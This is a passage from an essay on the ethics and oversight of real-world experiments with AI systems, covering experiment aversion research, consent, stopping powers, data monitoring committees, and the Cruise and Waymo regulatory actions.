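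The researchers ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine subjects from healthcare to self-driving cars. Each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on doctors' badges, others read that the director had it put on posters, and the rest read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. The badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern.

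In the four experiments where the researchers classified participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had asked the people affected by it either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, thought the result might come from adding together the people who object to each option. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert is each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. One of Meyer's scenarios, about two ways to get employees to join a retirement plan, fits this explanation well. About 19% objected to each policy and 37%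 to the test, which is close to the sum.

Meyer's participants each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate which policy each person would have liked least. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They criticised the hospital and drug scenarios for a different reason. Only the experimental version described a hospital director who knew of two ways to prevent deadly infections and gave each patient just one, for no stated reason.

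Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below people's own least-liked policy. In the retirement scenario, 42% of participants rated it below both policies, which can't be explained by adding up objections to each policy. Across all five scenarios, about a quarter called the experiment inappropriate while accepting both policies. But opinion was more divided than hostile, since 37% of participants ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

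Later findings differ on how general the effect is. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Nina Mazar and two colleagues found it in an exact repeat of one of Meyer's studies but not in six variations with different wording, countries and questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations had changed too many things at once to show which one mattered. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives.

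People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to approve of one. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) studied this using a German programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. Only 39% of participants thought a randomised test was the most moral way to run it. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test. This group was choosing for other people's households, and some of its members could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want better information.

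On balance, the evidence suggests that many people dislike some experiments more than the policies they test, though how many depends on the wording and the subject. An outcry therefore doesn't prove that an operator's trial was wrong. Meyer (2019) went further in slides for a talk, arguing that organisations with captive audiences, such as businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

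This argument works well for small choices. If staff already accept an AI that sends them reminders, the operator can compare two wordings without getting signed consent. The argument works less well for introducing an AI boss. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose policies that participants found acceptable, and none of their scenarios had an AI managing people. Someone who objects to having an AI manager at all can consistently object to a trial of one. The researchers accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

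A company might answer, as it could about the EU's testing rules, that it needs nobody's consent to put the AI in charge of all its shops. But legislators could remove this inconsistency either by dropping the consent requirement for trials or by requiring consent for full deployment too. If staff should have a say before a trial of an untested AI manager, they should also have one before it takes over every shop. Meyer's argument also concerns captive audiences, and employees' difficulty in leaving is the reason to doubt that they have agreed freely.

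### Consent to a bad design, and consent that nobody can withdraw

Consent can't make an unsafe or unfair experiment acceptable. The EDPB says that consent does not legitimise unnecessary and fundamentally unfair data collection. A blood thinner is just as dangerous to a patient who agrees to skip the questions about bleeding, and an unlawful rota is still unlawful if an employee signs it. The people who most need the work are the most likely to accept bad terms, so an operator that relies on consent alone may place the greatest risks on those with the least money. A reviewer should therefore judge the risks and the choice of subjects before looking at the consent form.

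Participants must be able to withdraw consent in practice without being penalised. In one of the European Data Protection Board's examples, an app works less well after a user withdraws consent to an unnecessary use of their data, which shows that the consent was never valid. By the same reasoning, an employee who gets fewer shifts after leaving an AI trial was never free to refuse.

Before the trial begins, an operator can test whether employees can withdraw by having one of them pretend to do so. The employee should need to tell only one named person, who is not the AI. The AI should lose access to the employee's schedule and messages that day, and a human should issue their next rota with the same hours. The operator should also know which records it can delete. Because it can't recall details that journalists have already published, it needs to ask for separate consent to publication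 shortly before releasing anything. If nobody at the shop can produce next week's rota without the AI, the operator should fix that before asking anyone to sign a consent form.

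## Who can stop an experiment

An employee who withdraws from a trial protects only themselves. If an AI manager treats the whole staff unlawfully, someone needs the power to stop the trial for everyone, including people who are afraid to complain. That power could belong to the operator, an independent committee, a regulator, the company that supplies the AI model, or the subjects.

| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they gain if it continues | Who can overrule them |
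|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything it records | Minutes | Results, income, publicity | Its owners, a regulator or a court |
| Independent committee | The data the operator agreed to send | Days, or at its next meeting | Usually only a fee | The operator, unless a contract makes a stop binding |
| Regulator | Reports, inspections, complaints | Days to weeks | No income, perhaps political credit | A court or the government |
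| Model supplier | Text that passes through its model | Minutes, once it knows of a problem | Fees and publicity | The operator, by switching models |
| Subjects | What happens to them and their colleagues | At once, but usually only for themselves | Wages, treatment or a job offer | The operator, if it carries on without them |

The operator knows the most and can act fastest, but it also has the strongest reasons to continue. Andon Labs could switch Luna off in minutes, but it would lose a finding and perhaps a news story. An operator can also have financial reasons to stop. If the shop's budget runs out, Andon Labs may want to end the experiment even if its staff would like it to continue.

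Subjects notice things that don't appear in records, such as colleagues no longer asking for leave, but they can rarely stop anything except their own participation. However, any Wikipedia administrator can block a faulty bot, and in Sweden a safety representative can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health until an inspector decides. A bad rota would not normally meet that test, though an operator could voluntarily give staff a similar power over schedules and discipline.

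### What a model supplier can do

An AI manager can't work without its model, so the model's supplier can stop an experiment immediately by cutting off access. But the supplier rarely knows when to do this, because even if it can read the text that passes through its model, a message about a barista's lateness looks much the same whether the café is real or simulated. The supplier also has reasons to let the experiment continue, since it earns fees from it and gets good publicity as long as the shop runs well.

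An operator can often continue an experiment after a supplier cuts off access to its model. Andon Labs moved Mona from Google's model to OpenAI's within about two months of opening the café, so losing one supplier might only have delayed the experiment. A supplier also can't take back a model that the operator has downloaded.

A sudden cut-off can hurt the staff as well. At Andon Market, the employee could not sell two mugs while Luna was offline. A week without Luna could have left the staff without a rota. Before providing a model for such an experiment, a supplier could ask the company to name a person who will take over if the AI is cut off, and someone outside the company who can request a suspension.

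### The committee that sees the results first

In medicine, the usual safeguard against the operator's conflict of interest is a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who regularly review a clinical trial's results while it is under way and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. The FDA's final guidance on these committees dates from 2006. A draft revision, the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), has not yet taken effect but gives a fuller account of current practice.

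The company or institution responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, usually appoints the committee's members. Most are doctors and experts in running trials, and at least one should be a statistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease or a close relative. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. For a trial of an AI manager, that would exclude strong supporters of the software and people campaigning to ban it.

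Normally, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see how the groups in the trial compare. A doctor who knew a new drug seemed to be failing might enrol different patients or look harder for side effects in one group. The sponsor can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment but leaves before the committee discusses the results by group. Even the ethics committee that approved the trial generally doesn't see the comparison.

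The comparison matters because many harms look ordinary one at a time. A few rare reactions are so typical of drugs that a single case can be enough to suspect the drug. But older patients have heart attacks anyway, so only a higher rate in the treated group would show that a drug causes them. Similarly, staff quit under human managers, so to find out whether an AI is driving people away, an operator with many shops would have to compare those run by the AI with similar ones run by people.

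The committee sees evidence of benefit as well as harm, because patients may reasonably accept a risk from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. It usually needs less proof to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit. The sponsor decides whether to follow the recommendation.

### A drug trial that ended in a day

Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, shows how well advice can work. About 15,000 patients with diabetes or cardiovascular disease took Lipitor, an established cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. Berenson (2006) reported in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* that outside scientists reviewed the results every month and that nobody inside Pfizer could see them.

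On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. The next evening, the committee called to recommend stopping the trial. In the torcetrapib group, 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in the other group.

About 1.1% of the torcetrapib group died, compared with 0.7% of the other group. A doctor treating a few dozen of the patients could not have noticed the difference. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap this large would appear in a single comparison only about 1% of the time, although checking every month makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. The torcetrapib group also had more heart failure.

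Pfizer's senior managers discussed the results by phone at 8 a.m. on Saturday and within three hours decided to stop the trial. The company told the FDA at 4 p.m., according to Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*. That night, it announced that it was abandoning the drug, in which it had invested nearly $1 billion.

Pfizer could have rejected the advice, but it would then have had to explain to the FDA, and perhaps later to a jury, why it had kept giving patients the drug after its own monitors reported the extra deaths. A company outside the research rules faces much less of this pressure. Even the Zurich researchers, whose project carried a university's name, ignored their committee's advice.

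### A committee for an AI manager

A committee that oversees an unregulated company therefore needs more than the right to give advice. The operator could agree in writing to pause the experiment as soon as the committee asks. It could keep the final decision on whether to end the experiment, but would have to publish its reasons if it disagreed with the committee. The model supplier could sign the same agreement and suspend access if the operator refused to pause. An unnecessary pause would delay the experiment by a few days, while ignoring a justified request could lead to an employee losing their job.

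Andon Labs could fairly object that a team of eight can't convene a panel of professors to watch one shop. The FDA accepts that a committee may be impractical for some short trials, and there are lighter forms of oversight. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a Swedish trial that cuts unnecessary routine tests in intensive care, assigns safety monitoring to two senior doctors who are not running the trial. They receive death rates and other safety figures every month and must begin a review if deaths in a unit cross a preset level. They can recommend suspending the change in one unit or ending the whole trial. An employment adviser and an experienced shop manager could do similar work for Andon Market by reading Luna's messages to staff and speaking to each employee once a month.

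### How California suspended Cruise

The fullest public record of a regulator stopping a trial of AI concerns driverless cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses a form of staged autonomy, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows commercial service. It shares authority over the cars with the California Public Utilities Commission. San Francisco had to ask the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before letting them expand in the city, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

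On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

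Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with the state (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that internet problems probably interfered in three meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the original collision.

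Cruise employees said that San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments watched the full video that day. The federal road safety agency received a copy within hours. The DMV, which had the power to suspend the permits, waited ten days for the same footage.

Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The investigation was limited because the lawyers did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

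A company under this much pressure should not choose which evidence reaches the regulator. A permit could require the car's complete recording to go automatically, within a day of any injury, to every authority that can suspend the permit.

The suspension took effect immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but the request would not pause the order. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) set no end date and let the department decide when Cruise had met the conditions for getting its permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect returned it to the first stage.

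### The freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo, Cruise's former rival, from freeways over incidents with no reported injuries. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two of them in the Bay Area. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV concluded that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

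On 11 November, the DMV added a ban on freeway driving, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It did not suspend Waymo's permit, so the cars could still drive on city streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California had no power to order a pause in those cities.

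Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But this overall figure shows little about how the cars behave around people repairing a freeway, so the DMV could accept it and still find the freeway driving too dangerous.

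### People who never agreed to share the road

The pedestrian in San Francisco had not chosen to use a Cruise car. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but cyclists, road workers and other drivers can avoid one only by staying off the road. The state's permit takes the place of these bystanders' consent.

Medical researchers have a related problem with emergency patients who are too ill to consent. An ethics committee can approve some emergency trials without everyone's consent, and these are the only trials for which FDA regulations require a data monitoring committee. The same reasoning supports an outside committee for driverless cars, with regular access to records of crashes and near misses. A road worker would be a sensible member. The DMV does part of this job, but it depends heavily on company reports and on what the public happens to see, such as the incident on Interstate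 280, which another driver filmed in a video that spread widely.

### What a stop must include

Stopping an AI can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over to get out of traffic. An AI manager that stops halfway through changing a rota could leave some staff with the old version and others with the new one. Operators should test the procedure for stopping as carefully as the system itself.

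A named person must be ready to take over the AI's work the same day an experiment is stopped, with the keys, passwords and authority to pay people. The operator could check this before the trial by switching the AI off for a day without warning that person.

People who relied on the AI also need support after the experiment stops. The ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, expects investigators to tell participants promptly when a trial stops early and to ensure they get appropriate therapy and follow-up. The FDA (2025) has issued the ICH guideline as its own guidance.

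Sometimes researchers must continue to monitor people after they stop recruiting. *Effects of the discontinuation of antihypertensive treatment on neuropsychiatric symptoms* tested whether nursing home residents with dementia would do better without their blood pressure drugs. In May 2021, a safety board advised the researchers to stop assigning new residents to the trial. The researchers kept following those already in it until October.

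When an experiment with an AI prescriber stops, a doctor should take over every open request before the patient's medicine runs out. When an experiment with an AI manager stops, the operator should honour the shifts already promised to staff and, if the shop closes, pay them for a notice period. The operator should set this money aside at the start, since the experiment may stop because it has run out of money.

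Dismissals, warnings and rejections that the AI has proposed but nobody has carried out should be put on hold. Approved leave should stand, because people may already have booked a holiday. Someone then has to review the decisions the AI made after the fault began, which may have been weeks before anyone noticed it, and restore any lost pay or shifts.

The operator must also preserve the records before anyone repairs the system. An AI manager's records include the model version, stored notes, instructions and every message from the people supervising it. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people but could not conclusively determine which video the DMV had seen. An outside custodian could keep a copy of an AI manager's records from the first day and give access only to investigators, because the files would contain private information about staff.

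A restart should require approval from whoever can order a stop. Waymo had already halted its California freeway rides once in 2026 before the November ban, so an operator's belief that it has fixed a problem isn't enough to justify a restart. The operator should show that the fix works, for example by driving past real roadworks with a safety driver, and return the system to full independence in stages.

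An operator that needs permission to restart an experiment may hesitate to pause it voluntarily. A regulator could let the operator end a short precautionary pause without permission, as long as nobody has been harmed and the operator reports the reason for the pause.

### The cost of stopping too early

Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on the trips that Waymo's cars make. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes holds for those trips, its cars would have 18. A ban that sent every passenger back to a human driver would then lead to 82 more injury crashes.

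Nobody could identify the people injured because driverless cars were banned, whereas a pedestrian trapped under one makes national news. Regulators therefore have a reason to stop an experiment too early, while operators have a reason to let it run too long. A regulator that orders a long suspension should publish its estimate of the harm from both continuing and stopping, but it shouldn't have to finish that estimate before an emergency stop.

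Stopping only part of an experiment can avoid much of the harm of stopping all of it. The freeway ban, for example, left Waymo's city service running. Medical committees also sometimes stop only part of a trial. In *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*, safety concerns led the committee to recommend in May 2022 that researchers stop recruiting patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen. It encouraged them to keep recruiting patients on ventilation, which they did until funding ended in March 2024. Similarly, if a problem arose with blood thinners in Utah, the AI could stop renewing those and still renew allergy tablets.

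Stopping an experiment early can also distort its results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, warns that researchers who check the results after very few events, without statistical rules, are likely to stop at a random high point and greatly overestimate the benefit. A company that ended its trial of an AI interviewer after one excellent week would make the same mistake. The guide recommends that researchers report why a trial stopped, who made the decision and what part the funder played. Companies that test AI on people could publish the same information.

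A pause harms the public more if the AI does the job better than the person it replaces. Waymo has evidence that its AI is better at driving in general, and the recruitment experiment in the Philippines found a small advantage for applicants. Andon Labs has never compared Luna with a human manager. If Luna were paused for a week, the company would lose some data and perhaps some sales, but the staff would lose nothing as long as they kept their pay and had a person to ask about their shifts.
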